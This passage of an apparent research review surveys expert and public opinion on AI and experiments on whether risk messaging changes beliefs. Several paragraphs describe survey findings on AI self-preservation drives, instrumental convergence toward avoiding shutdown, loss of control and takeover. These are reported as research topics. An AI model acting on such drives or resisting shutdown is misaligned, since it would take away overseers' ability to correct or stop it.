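Gender explains a little of the gap between experts and the public. Among Pew's experts, 63% of men but only 36% of women expected AI to have a positive effect on the country. These figures imply that about three-quarters of the experts were men. With equal numbers of men and women, about 50% of the experts would have expected a positive effect, still 33 points above the public's figure.

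The Pew comparison is now two years old, but Stanford University's 2026 AI Index still relies on it (Rossi 2026, *When experts and the public see AI differently*). American adults under 30 have become much more worried about AI since the comparison, and researchers may have changed their minds too.

### More disagreement about benefits than harms

The UCL survey gave researchers lists of possible benefits and harms and compared their choices with those of the British public. Less than 1% of researchers, but 36% of the public, thought AI could not have any positive effect on people's lives. On harms, both groups chose the same top three: disinformation, use of personal data without consent, and cybercrime. (Fourth place went to worse customer service among the public and to less social contact among researchers.)

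Pew found that experts and the public were similarly concerned about several harms. Among experts, 70% were extremely or very concerned about people getting inaccurate information from AI, compared with 66% of the public, and 55% of each group were as concerned about bias in AI decisions. Experts were much less concerned than the public about job losses (25% vs. 56%) and loss of human connection (37% vs. 57%). However, they were more likely to expect fewer jobs for truck drivers (62% vs. 33%).

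The German ratings make it possible to estimate how much each kind of judgment contributes to the gap. Brauner and colleagues calculated how the public's view of AI's overall value depended on its judgments of risk and benefit:

$$\text{value} = -3.6 - 0.361 \times \text{risk} + 0.703 \times \text{benefit}$$

On average, the experts rated benefits 20.5 points higher than the public did and risks 15.4 points lower. In the public's formula, the difference in benefits is worth 14.4 points of value, about two and a half times the 5.6 points for the difference in risks. Together these make 20 points, more than the actual gap of about 16, because the experts' own formula gave less weight to risk but also gave less weight to benefit and had a lower starting point.

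Researchers and the public also want similar things from government. In the Pew survey, 57% of experts and 55% of the public wanted more control over how AI is used in their own lives. About six in ten of the public and 56% of experts worried more about regulation not going far enough than about it going too far. In the UCL survey, two-thirds of researchers agreed that people who create AI systems should be held responsible for their effects.

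It is less clear whether AI researchers and the public agree about training AI on other people's work. Loakman and Lin found that 31% of practitioners and 4% of the public would let companies train on copyrighted material without consent. But UCL researchers found that 47% of academics and 43% of industry researchers would require explicit permission from creators, compared with 37% of the British public. Excluding the quarter of the public who had no opinion raises the public's figure to 49%, about the same as those for academics and industry researchers. UCL's question also let people choose a compromise, in which creators could opt out.

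### How researchers disagree about transformative AI

AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023 and published the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025). One question asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Kestin and Soares report that the 1,321 people who answered gave a median probability of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. Since half of them said 5% or less, the other half must have averaged at least 27%, a difference that is lost when their answers are reduced to a single "expert estimate". According to *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025), between 38% and 51% of the researchers gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction.

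Wording affects researchers' answers, as it does the public's. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recounts a 2023 survey in which the median researcher expected an even chance by 2047 of machines that can do most jobs at least as well as a typical person. When the survey asked about "full automation of labor" instead, the median date was more than 69 years later. The researchers who replied may also not be typical of the field. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher who ignored the invitation, said in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that such surveys may attract junior people and those keen to have their voices heard.

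Existential risk seems to worry researchers much less in the UCL survey, where 3% named it when asked for the one thing that most worried them. More named malicious use (11%), misinformation (9%) or jobs (7%). O'Donovan and colleagues take this as a corrective to the attention that extinction gets. But a researcher who thinks extinction is 5% likely could reasonably name misinformation, because it has already happened. The 3% also leaves out answers in neighbouring categories, such as alignment and control (4%), advanced AI (2%), unspecified safety fears (1.6%) and human disempowerment (1%). Even with these added, most researchers named something else. The total is at most 12%, since some answers fell into more than one category, and some were about present systems.

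Newer panels show as much disagreement. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts to choose their three main concerns for 2025–2030 from a list of 24. Only 27% chose the most common concern, weapons and cyberattacks. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous questions in mathematics that each carry a $1 million reward, by 2040. A quarter of the panel thought it 81% likely and another quarter only 30% likely. AI solved one in September 2026, so the doubters had underestimated the pace of progress.

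*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with postgraduate training, publications or work experience in AI. Their answers formed two clusters. People in the first saw AI as a tool that humans can control. They tended to think that future AI will have no goals of its own, that people can always turn it off if it behaves badly, and that the risk of catastrophe is exaggerated. People in the second expected advanced AI to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and took catastrophe more seriously. Across the whole sample, 43% thought that catastrophic risks are overstated and 51% expected self-preservation drives to emerge, but 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

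Many of these experts did not know the basic ideas of AI safety research. One is *instrumental convergence*, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same intermediate aims, such as avoiding being switched off, because these help with almost any goal. Only 21% knew it well or fairly well, and 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. For *scalable oversight*, meaning ways to supervise AI more capable than its supervisors, the figures were 23% and 58%.

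Field suggests that experts' scepticism about AI risk may come more from unfamiliarity with safety research than from disagreement with it. This extends the deficit model from the public to experts. Experts who knew the safety ideas were more worried. For example, 15% of those familiar with scalable oversight thought people could always turn a misbehaving AI off, compared with 41% of the rest.

A few safety researchers may account for much of that difference, however. About 26 people knew scalable oversight, and about four of them thought AI could always be turned off. Up to ten of the 26 may have been safety researchers, who almost all rejected the idea. Without them, the figure would be four out of 16, or 25%, and the group would be too small to distinguish that reliably from 41%. People who already worry about AI also have more reason to read about its dangers. Field also had participants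 read a short passage about AI, and their opinions hardly changed. The most worried participants knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning, so each side may know the literature that interests it.

Researchers' views also vary by where they work. In Pew's survey, 60% of experts at universities had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at private companies. UCL found that researchers at companies were more likely to think the public worries too much about AI's risks.

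### Feelings after AI's mathematical proofs

Pew's figures on excitement and concern are the best measure in this report of how AI experts feel, but they date from 2024. The evidence from 2026 is anecdotal and comes mostly from mathematicians, who generally don't build AI but have watched it do the hardest part of their work.

After AI solved a Millennium Prize problem in September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics, published a worried open letter (Gans, *The Mathematicians are struggling*, 2026). On 6 October OpenAI released more than 350 further results. One mathematician said that a human who had done this would get "an instant Fields Medal" (The Straits Times, *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’: Mathematics reels after new OpenAI release*, 2026).

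In the following days, the website Proofs and Prompts collected short responses from mathematicians for *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026). Roman Sauer was "stunned" to find one of his own favourite techniques in the solutions to two very different problems. Tim Santens called the results "almost unbelievable" and expected mathematical research to need a massive transformation. The respondents chose to take part, so there is no way to know how typical they are.

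Mathematicians have reacted to AI with both excitement and grief. Xena's blog post *To grieve, or not to grieve?* (2026) reports that its author is "extremely excited" about the future of mathematics but that many colleagues are upset, and compares their reactions to the stages of grief. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026) also describes grief and anger. The Association for Human Mathematics condemned OpenAI's release, complaining that mathematicians had not asked for the work. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson notes that the association's members speak only for themselves.

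The same person can be both impressed and alarmed by AI. In *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics* (2026), a mathematician writes of being thrilled by AI's abilities "in a vacuum", but says that students and researchers without permanent jobs are "freaking out". In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), Klainerman reports that many younger researchers wonder whether a career in mathematics still makes sense. Klainerman thinks it does, because mathematics involves inventing concepts as well as proving theorems, and blames confident predictions of superhuman AI for demoralising the young. These accounts come mostly from established mathematicians describing their juniors, so they are weak evidence of how the juniors feel. Still, the fears they describe resemble those of young adults who see AI as a threat to entry-level jobs.

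According to Klainerman, others at Anthropic backed the warning of the researcher who quit in September. This shows that some AI researchers are worried too, but not how many.

### Dread, unfamiliarity and the affect heuristic

Psychologists have compared expert and public views of technology since the 1970s. In the *psychometric paradigm*, which Paul Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues developed, people rate many dangers on a series of scales, and researchers look for qualities that predict which dangers seem riskiest. Two main groups of qualities help to predict how risky the public finds something. *Dread*, the stronger predictor, covers dangers that feel uncontrollable, catastrophic and imposed on people against their will. *Unfamiliarity* covers dangers that are new, hard to observe and poorly understood. Experts' ratings tend to follow estimates of actual harm. The public can therefore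 fear a nuclear accident more than driving, even though driving kills far more people.

Transformative AI would score high on both. Experts would also find it hard to base their judgments on estimates of actual harm, because there are no past cases to count. The German scenarios give some idea of whether this explains the gap. All figures below run from −100 to 100.

| In ten years, AI … | Risk: experts | Risk: public | Likelihood: experts | Likelihood: public |
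|---|---|---|---|---|
| drives cars independently | −11 | 36 | 60 | 69 |
| is more intelligent than humans | 16 | 49 | −6 | 18 |
| can no longer be controlled | 44 | 57 | −24 | 18 |
| destroys humanity | 31 | 42 | −76 | −20 |
| destroys many jobs | 46 | 49 | 57 | 46 |
| supervises our private life | 65 | 67 | 61 | 56 |
| knows everything about me | 74 | 61 | 35 | 44 |

Only about 25 experts rated each scenario, so a difference between experts and the public needs to be around 25 points to be convincing. On risk, the gap is that large for driverless cars and superior intelligence, which are less familiar to the public than to AI researchers, but close to zero for surveillance and job losses, which are familiar to both groups. This fits the idea that unfamiliarity makes AI seem riskier to the public.

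Dread explains the difference between researchers and the public less well. Their risk ratings differ by only 11 to 13 points for the two most frightening scenarios, loss of control and the destruction of humanity. They differ much more on whether these will happen, by 42 and 56 points. So researchers seem calmer about catastrophe mainly because they think it unlikely. This is only a rough test, because Brauner and colleagues asked about risk without measuring how much dread or unfamiliarity people felt.

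The *affect heuristic* is a shortcut in which people judge a technology by how they feel about it. People who like AI will tend to see it as more useful and safer than people who dislike it do. But a technology can be both very useful and very dangerous, so if people who see more risk also tend to see less benefit, their feelings may be driving both judgments.

In the German study, people who rated AI's risks higher tended to rate its benefits lower, and this pattern was much stronger among the public (a correlation of −0.64) than among experts (−0.30). Part of the correlation has nothing to do with people's feelings about AI, because participants rated different scenarios, and someone who happened to get several harmful, useless ones would rate risk high and benefit low. This applies to both groups, so it probably doesn't explain the difference between them.

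Other evidence suggests that researchers are better at judging AI's risks and benefits separately. O'Donovan and colleagues describe a survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Luye Bao and colleagues, which found that 41% of the scientists saw both high risks and high benefits in AI, compared with 21% of the public. Only 21% of the scientists were simply positive. The affect heuristic may therefore explain why members of the public who dislike AI see so little good in it, but it can't explain why researchers like AI more in the first place.

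### Knowledge, self-selection, money and control

Researchers' greater knowledge is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because knowledge would need a much larger effect on attitudes than it has had for other technologies. If attitudes follow a bell curve, the difference between 17% positive among the public and 56% among researchers is about 1.1 standard deviations. Allum and colleagues found that attitudes to science in general were 0.14 standard deviations more positive for each additional standard deviation of knowledge. At that rate, researchers would have to be about eight standard deviations more knowledgeable than the public. Years of specialist training may affect attitudes more than a few extra points on a science quiz, but it is hard to believe the effect is that much larger. Differences in knowledge are also unlikely to explain the 27-point gap between male and female experts.

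Self-selection is more plausible as a main cause. People who expect great things from AI have more reason to make it their career, so researchers were probably more positive than average before they studied it. Worry can also attract people to the field, as it does many safety researchers, which would help explain why researchers are so divided. Measuring how much selection matters would require surveying students before they choose a field and again some years later. If future AI researchers are already as positive at 18 as their professors, neither knowledge nor salary can explain why they are more positive than the public.

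Loakman and Lin suggest that money influences practitioners' views on copyright, because AI jobs pay well and free training data helps people in those jobs succeed. The difference between company and university researchers in Pew's survey fits this. But company pay can't be the main reason for researchers' optimism. In the UCL survey, 77% of respondents worked at universities or research organisations, and 87% of all respondents thought that AI's benefits at least balanced its risks. Even if everyone who worked elsewhere thought so, at least 83% of those at universities or research organisations must have as well. Company researchers were also about as likely as academics to want limits on training data, even though such limits would go against their employers' interests.

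A broader kind of self-interest may matter more than salary. AI brings its researchers grants, status and interesting problems, and three-quarters of Pew's experts expected to benefit from it personally. Mathematicians can follow technical arguments at least as well as AI researchers, but AI threatens the work they love, and many seem to be grieving. Similarly, Brauner's academics rated AI that writes scientific articles by itself as fairly useless (−20), while the public thought it slightly useful (9). With so few experts per scenario, and 71 scenarios to pick from, that difference could be chance. If it is real, researchers become less enthusiastic about AI when it threatens their own jobs.

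Researchers may also feel calmer because they feel more in control. The survey evidence is mixed, perhaps because people's control over AI in their own lives differs from humanity's control over AI. Pew's experts were as likely as the public to want more control over AI in their own lives, so working on AI doesn't seem to make people feel in charge of how others use it on them. But the German experts were much more confident than the public that humanity will keep AI under control. Field's respondents were divided on much the same issue, and those who believed that people can always switch AI off were less worried about catastrophe. That belief is a prediction about how future AI will behave, and researchers who know the technology equally well still disagree about it.

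## Do messages about AI's risks and benefits change minds?

A short message about AI can change what people say they believe about it a few minutes later. It changes their views on regulation less, and the little evidence on political action suggests hardly any effect. Researchers have rarely checked whether the changes last. In the one large experiment where they did, they found no remaining effect on policy views about two months later, though they could have missed a smaller one.

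The best evidence comes from survey experiments that randomly assign which message each person sees. Because the groups are alike on average beforehand, a clear difference in their answers afterwards is probably due to the message. A message's *treatment effect* is the average change it causes in people's answers, compared with a group that did not see it. Most of these experiments test *framing*, which means presenting the same subject so that one aspect of it stands out.

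### Beliefs and policy views

In an experiment published in *Science Communication* in 2025, researchers randomly assigned American adults from an opt-in panel to three groups. One group read only a brief definition of AI. The second also read a mock news article of about 400 words on AI's benefits, such as better diagnoses and lessons fitted to each pupil. The third read an article of similar length that covered the same areas of life but warned of errors, surveillance and pupils who never learn to write.

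All three groups then rated the effect of future AI on jobs, health care, public safety, education and quality of life, on a seven-point scale. The benefits article raised the average rating by 0.40 points relative to the group that read no article, and the risks article lowered it by 0.80. The risks article also made people rate federal regulation as more important, but only by 0.21 points. The benefits article had no clear effect on views about regulation.

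Bad news appeared to have twice the effect of good news, but a flaw in the design makes this uncertain. The researchers removed people who spent less than 30 seconds on their article, but the comparison group had no article to read. This left 1,330 people in the comparison group and 829 and 877 in the two article groups. If the groups started out equal, more than a third of those given an article were removed, and the rest were probably more patient readers than the comparison group. Comparing the two article groups with each other avoids most of this problem. They differed by 1.2 points, so the articles clearly had an effect, though the effect of each one is less certain.

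Shorter messages seem to have less effect. In an earlier American experiment with one-sentence messages, 58% of people who read no message supported developing AI, compared with 59% of those who read a hopeful sentence and 55% of those who read a warning that AI could end humanity.

Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, tested messages on a narrower subject, AI and the environment. They randomly assigned 2,142 Americans to read either nothing or a short text. Some texts described how AI can save energy, and others described how much electricity it uses. They preregistered the experiment, publishing their hypotheses and planned analysis in advance so that they couldn't pick whichever results looked best afterwards.

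People rated AI's effect on the environment from −100 (negative) to 100 (positive), and the average was 8.5 among those who read nothing. Reading a favourable text raised the average by 20.5 points, and reading an unfavourable one lowered it by 29.4. Whether the text came from a scientist or a journalist made almost no difference. Every version also made people feel less informed about AI and the environment, perhaps because they had not realised how much there was to know.

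The unfavourable text raised support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies by only 5.4 points on a scale of the same length, perhaps partly because support was already fairly high. But the favourable text, which was largely about energy use in buildings, raised support for subsidising AI-controlled heating and cooling by 15.4 points. Messages seem to have the most effect on the opinions most closely related to their content.

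Other experiments have found smaller effects or none. Silva Luna, Bilandzic and Bürger (2026), in *Effects of Framing and Identity Cues in Science Communication*, found that Germans who read an article presenting AI as progress trusted it more than those whose article stressed risk, but the effects were modest. Field randomly assigned the AI experts in the survey to read either one of three warnings about advanced technology or an ordinary news article about AI, and their opinions hardly changed. But only 87 of the 111 experts reached the final part of the survey, around 22 per text, so Field could have detected only a very large effect.

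### From opinions to petitions

Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, tested whether messages also make people willing to act. In autumn 2024 they recruited 11,418 adults in the United States, Germany and Italy for a preregistered experiment. They randomly assigned each person to read nothing or one of three speeches about AI and automation by a fictitious politician. In the optimistic speech, the politician predicted new jobs and promised to promote the technology. In the pessimistic one, the politician predicted fewer and worse jobs and promised to protect workers. The balanced speech combined the two.

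Among people who read no speech, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic speech raised this share by 6.7 percentage points and the balanced speech by 4.0, while the optimistic speech lowered it by 2.6. The pessimistic speech also raised by 12.1 points the share who gave job losses as a reason.

The researchers then offered respondents three petitions on Change.org, one for each point of view. Among respondents who were given no speech, 45% were willing to sign one of them. The pessimistic speech had no significant effect on willingness to sign, while the optimistic and balanced speeches reduced it by 3.0 and 3.5 points. The speech that most increased people's desire for politicians to act therefore did not make them more willing to sign a petition.

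Almost 43% of the whole sample said they intended to sign, but only about 3% did. Some may have given up because the link appeared only at the end of the survey. The researchers couldn't match signatures to speeches, so the effects above are on whether people said they would sign.

Battiston and colleagues conclude that politicians have little to gain from making AI a political issue. But *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study in *Public Opinion Quarterly* which found that North Americans' beliefs about AI's economic effects tend to follow existing political divisions, which politicians could easily exploit. Both conclusions could be right, because a fictitious politician doesn't have the loyal following that a real party leader can have, and American attitudes to AI have become more partisan since 2024.

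### Do warnings of extinction distract from present harms?

Some critics object to warnings about extinction because they think these distract from harm AI already does, such as biased decisions and misinformation. This is the *distraction hypothesis*. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to a *Nature* editorial, quotes the editors' view that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive".

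*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) describes several forms of the argument. The simplest is that attention and resources spent on a hypothetical catastrophe are not available for present problems. The AI researcher Timnit Gebru sees the warnings as a diversion by people who invest heavily in AI companies. Others fear that talk of catastrophe makes present problems worse, for example by adding to the tensions behind an AI arms race.

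In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether warnings about existential risk distract readers from AI's immediate harms. They ran three preregistered experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 people from an opt-in panel. The first and third recruited 3,000 and 4,800 Americans, and the second recruited 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons. They randomly assigned participants to see either no headlines or five headlines with short introductions, all on one subject: existential risks, immediate risks or benefits. They used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times*, so that the groups would differ in subject but not in style.

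The headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. In the first experiment, people also rated AI as slightly more capable of causing immediate harms, by 0.18 points. Those ratings should have fallen if the headlines had distracted people from immediate harms.

Only the second experiment gave the distraction hypothesis any real support. People who had seen existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but this just missed statistical significance after the researchers corrected for multiple tests. In the larger third experiment, the rating was 0.11 points higher, which could easily be chance. Averaging the two gives a fall of about 0.15 points, which is hard to distinguish from no change.

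People considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones, whatever they had read. The experiments are therefore good evidence that reading a few headlines about extinction doesn't make people stop caring about bias or misinformation.

But a rating scale can't test the part of the argument about limited resources. A reader can rate two dangers as serious, but a minister has to choose which one to fund, and a newspaper editor which one to put on the front page. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on human-like AI, similarly treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open the effect on funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

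### Which messages do people find most compelling?

A message can raise concern and still be a poor choice for a campaign if another message would do better. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, compared 18 messages about the risks of AI in an October 2025 survey of 1,063 Americans. There were three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each respondent answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four messages. This method, called *maximum difference scaling*, prevents people from giving everything a high score.

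Messages about jobs scored best on average, those about children also did well, and those about existential risk came last. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, ahead of inequality and mental health. One unpopular message about an AI therapist lowered the mental health score, which shows that a theme's score can depend heavily on which three sentences are chosen to represent it.

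The survey doesn't show that warnings about extinction fail, because a message can rank last even if all 18 work. The survey had no comparison group that saw no messages, and the researchers didn't measure whether anyone's opinion changed. They were looking for messages that would lead people to sign a petition or contact a representative, but people may be poor judges of what would persuade them to do either.

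Battiston and colleagues' experiment is a better test of whether warnings about jobs mobilise people. A pessimistic speech about jobs did not make people more willing to sign a petition. Trippenbach and colleagues found a possible reason in focus groups, where people cared about jobs but rarely connected the danger to politics, and often saw retraining as their own responsibility.

### Before-and-after studies

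In several studies of warnings about extinction, researchers ask people the same question before and after a message, with no comparison group. One of the first was by the Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns to make such risks better known. Its *Paper Summary* describes ten surveys, each with 50 American or Dutch participants, who read an article or watched a video, such as a CNN item on Stephen Hawking's fear that AI could end the human race. The participants' average estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%.

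The researchers also asked participants to list events that could cause human extinction. After reading the article or watching the video, 40% on average ranked AI higher or mentioned it for the first time. However, the researchers counted every move up as an effect and every move down as no effect. Even if the article or video did nothing, some people would have changed their answers at random, and half of those changes would have counted as effects.

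Greg Kestin of Harvard and Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, surveyed the audience at a Harvard event in March 2026 for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Soares co-wrote. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes, and Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments, before the audience asked questions. The median estimate of the probability of human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power rose from 50% beforehand to 70% afterwards.

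The 20-point rise in the median overstates the change. People chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60% and 60–80%, and the median is the midpoint of the range that the middle person chose. If that person moves up one range, the median rises by 20 points. The average estimate rose by only about 6 points, from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people who answered both times, 61% didn't change their answer, 33% moved up and 7% moved down.

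Self-selection limits what we can learn about the public from this event, because people who attend a talk arguing that AI will kill everyone are not typical. The audience started with a median of 50%, and 93% already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority. That left little room for agreement to rise, and it was 96% afterwards. Also, 40 of the 129 people who answered beforehand have no matching answers from afterwards. If those who found the talk unconvincing were more likely to leave early or ignore the second survey, the measured change is too large.

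A second problem is the *demand effect*, in which people guess what the researchers hope to find and answer accordingly. Making answers anonymous helps only a little when the audience has just spent an hour with the speaker and is answering the same questions again.

*Effective AI Outreach*, which argues for a mass movement on AI safety, reports a study of 100 people, 20 of them friends and family of Wilson, who ran it. Wilson gave each person one of four texts about catastrophic risks, chosen at random, and then asked whether reading it had affected their concern. Three of the five possible answers were degrees of "more concerned", one was "no change" and one was "less concerned". Unsurprisingly, 79% said they were more concerned. Everyone read a warning, so the study can compare the texts with each other but not with reading nothing. It found no statistically significant differences between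 the texts.

Random assignment doesn't prevent demand effects either. Someone who has just read five headlines about AI catastrophe can guess what the survey is about, while someone in the comparison group gets no such hint. Demand effects may therefore explain part of the changes in belief in all these experiments, but they are unlikely to explain everything. If respondents had only been trying to please the researchers, those who read the pessimistic speech should also have promised more signatures, especially since promising took no effort.

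Before-and-after studies can still suggest what to investigate. At Harvard, people who had heard little about the subject moved up by 12 points on average, compared with 3 points for those who had heard a great deal. This could be because newcomers are more easily swayed by social pressure from others in the room or, more simply, because the arguments were new to them. A comparison group that attended a talk on another subject would help rule out changes unrelated to the arguments.

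### Do the changes last?

Battiston and colleagues questioned 2,991 of their respondents again about two months later and found no remaining differences between the groups in demand for intervention or in support for any particular policy. With around 750 people per group, they would probably have detected the pessimistic speech's full effect of 6.7 points if it had lasted, but they could easily have missed an effect half that size. A lot had also happened in the meantime, including Donald Trump's election and the fall of the German government. The effect probably shrank considerably, but it may not have vanished.

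Evidence from another kind of persuasion suggests that surveys exaggerate how much messages matter in ordinary life. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) tested whether a chatbot could change people's views on political proposals such as a universal basic income. In a survey experiment with 1,406 people, one open conversation moved views by 0.36 standard deviations, enough to move a typical person from the middle to about the 64th percentile. Eight weeks of hidden persuasion in daily life had hardly any effect. This evidence is indirect because the messages came from AI but were not about AI. Still, survey experiments on AI's risks have the same weakness, because respondents read one text closely when a researcher pays them to, and they answer before they hear the other side or forget what they read. Battiston and colleagues even made people answer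 questions about the speech correctly before continuing.

Campaigns can repeat their message, but no survey experiment on AI's risks has tested repetition. Repeating a message might make its effect last, though opponents can repeat theirs too.

### Belief, priority and action

The results look contradictory unless we separate them by outcome. The table below gives most changes as a percentage of the scale's full range, so that changes on different scales can be compared.

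| Warning | Belief about AI | Regulation or intervention | Willingness to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headlines about extinction | 6–7% of the scale | not reported | not reported |
| Article on several risks | 13% of the scale | 4% of the scale | not measured |
| Text on AI's energy use | 15% of the scale | 3% of the scale | not measured |
| Speech on job losses | 12 more people in 100 cited job losses | 7 more people in 100 wanted intervention | no clear change |

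In each experiment that measured both, the warning changed beliefs more than policy views. This is probably because a text about electricity use directly addresses beliefs about electricity use, but not which laws to support. Readers may believe the text without changing their policy views, because they distrust the government or already favoured regulation for another reason.

People who come to see AI as riskier don't necessarily make it a higher priority, because it would have to overtake other issues. Someone may raise their estimate of the chance of extinction from 13% to 20% and still care more about the cost of living. In The Argument's poll, most voters who thought extinction likely did not put AI among their two most important issues. A single article or talk that moves an estimate by 6 or 7 points is unlikely to change how people rank AI. The Harvard survey asked whether AI risk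 should be *a* global priority, which people can agree with without ranking any other issue lower.

Acting on an opinion takes time and usually some hope of achieving something, but people can be persuaded to do it. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that conversations with AI had sizeable effects on political behaviour, though it notes that research in other fields often finds that attitudes and behaviour don't move together. Unlike a news article, a conversation can answer a person's own objections and lead up to a particular request. So we shouldn't assume that warnings about AI will produce action just because they raise concern, or that nothing could produce it.

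### Extinction or nearer harms first?

People who want stronger safeguards disagree about which danger to mention first. Trippenbach and colleagues make the most detailed case for starting with nearer harms. They argue that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and have no personal experience that resembles an AI takeover. They also say that three years of prominent warnings about extinction produced no mass movement, whereas online searches about regulating AI rose after news of suicides linked to chatbots.

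Their strongest argument is that outrage over one harm can lead to independent audits, safety tests before release and legal liability, which would also help against catastrophic risks. Someone who cares only about preventing extinction could therefore have good reason to talk about AI's effects on children and jobs.

The psychological part is weaker. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that these mechanisms operate with AI. In their own ranking, messages about weapons of mass destruction ranked above messages about inequality, which fits badly with the idea that people turn away from reminders of death. In 2025 they saw no strong evidence that concern about extinction was growing, but polls in 2026 found considerably more concern than in 2023.

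One argument for leading with extinction is that few people think of AI as a possible cause unprompted. According to the Existential Risk Observatory, over 90% of people in its research did not mention AI or robots when asked to name three possible causes of human extinction. If people haven't considered a danger, a campaign about something else is unlikely to bring it to mind. Wilson adds that the nuclear disarmament movement turned a frightening, abstract danger into a political issue, and that governments then responded.

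Supporters of this approach can also argue that it is more honest. If campaigners mainly fear extinction but talk about jobs, they may win measures that don't address their real concern. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge part of this risk, warning that campaigns on nearer harms could get no further than age limits for chatbots. In an online discussion of the Existential Risk Observatory's results, one reader objected to measuring success by how many people acquire a new nightmare. Someone from the research side replied that people have a right to know and can handle the emotions.

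A third group would avoid stories of inevitable harm. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) advises communicators to explain how people can design AI to reduce bias and serve the public. Its research included interviews, discussion groups and survey experiments with a total of 8,255 Americans between 2022 and 2024, according to its *Methods Supplement* (2026). This advice is better suited to organisations that want AI to develop fairly than to those that want to stop or delay it.

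Much of the evidence in this dispute comes from people with a stake in it. Trippenbach and colleagues work for advocacy and campaign organisations, the Existential Risk Observatory and Wilson campaign on extinction, and Soares both gave the talk and measured its effect. All of them reported results that favour the approach they already preferred, and none of their studies included a group that received no message. The four large experiments by academics all had such a group, but none was designed to compare the two approaches as ways of mobilising people.

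Hoes and Gilardi came closest to testing whether warnings about AI lead people to act. They showed some people headlines about extinction and others headlines about immediate harms, and asked about signing a petition for responsible AI development. But their article is about distraction and doesn't report whether either set of headlines produced more signatures. Current evidence supports neither the claim that warnings about extinction are useless nor the claim that they will build a movement. To find out, researchers would have to randomly assign people to a warning about extinction, a warning about jobs or no warning, and then count how many in each group had contacted a representative a few months later.

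## When do explanations and warnings backfire?

Most messages about AI have modest effects, but communicators also worry about a *backfire effect*, in which a message moves people away from the position it argues for. Experiments on individuals rarely find one, even when the message is frightening. Societies have turned against technologies after experts told them not to worry, but in the best-known cases people were also reacting to what companies and governments had done.

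### Corrections

*When Corrections Fail* (Nyhan and Reifler, 2010) made the term "backfire effect" famous. In the study, 130 American undergraduates read a mock news article about a speech by President George W. Bush that could suggest Iraq had possessed weapons of mass destruction before the 2003 invasion. For some students, chosen at random, the article also included a correction, which described an official report that found no stockpiles. Among conservatives, 64% of those who read the correction agreed that Iraq had had the weapons, compared with 32% of those who did not read it. Among everyone else, the correction lowered agreement from 22% to 13%.

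Nyhan and Reifler suggested that people who mentally argue against unwelcome information can end up with more reasons for their view than they started with. But only 33 of the students were conservatives, so the margin of error for the 32-point gap is about as large as the gap itself, though the main analysis, which used finer scales of agreement and ideology, found a statistically significant result. In a second experiment a few months later, with simpler wording, the correction made conservatives *less* likely to believe the weapons existed.

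Larger studies have mostly failed to find the backfire effect. One series of five experiments tested corrections on 52 issues with more than 10,100 people, and none backfired. Guess and Coppock (2018), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, found no backlash in three experiments, even under conditions where theory predicts it. Swire-Thompson, DeGutis and Lazer (2020), in *Searching for the backfire effect*, review other failed attempts to find the effect and problems in measuring it. Nyhan has also changed position, and in *Why “backfire effects” do not explain the durability of political misperceptions* (2021) says that two of the five original experiments found backfire and calls it "extremely rare in practice".

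Even when a correction doesn't backfire, people often keep using the false information in their reasoning, as *Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections* explains. The effects of corrections also fade. After Barack Obama released his full birth certificate in April 2011, more Americans accepted that he was born in the United States, but by 2012 the share had fallen back to its earlier level. Nyhan attributes such reversals partly to politicians and media who keep repeating the false claim.

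The experiments with messages about AI fit this pattern. None clearly moved average beliefs in the wrong direction, although a small group could have moved that way without it showing in the average.

### Pressure

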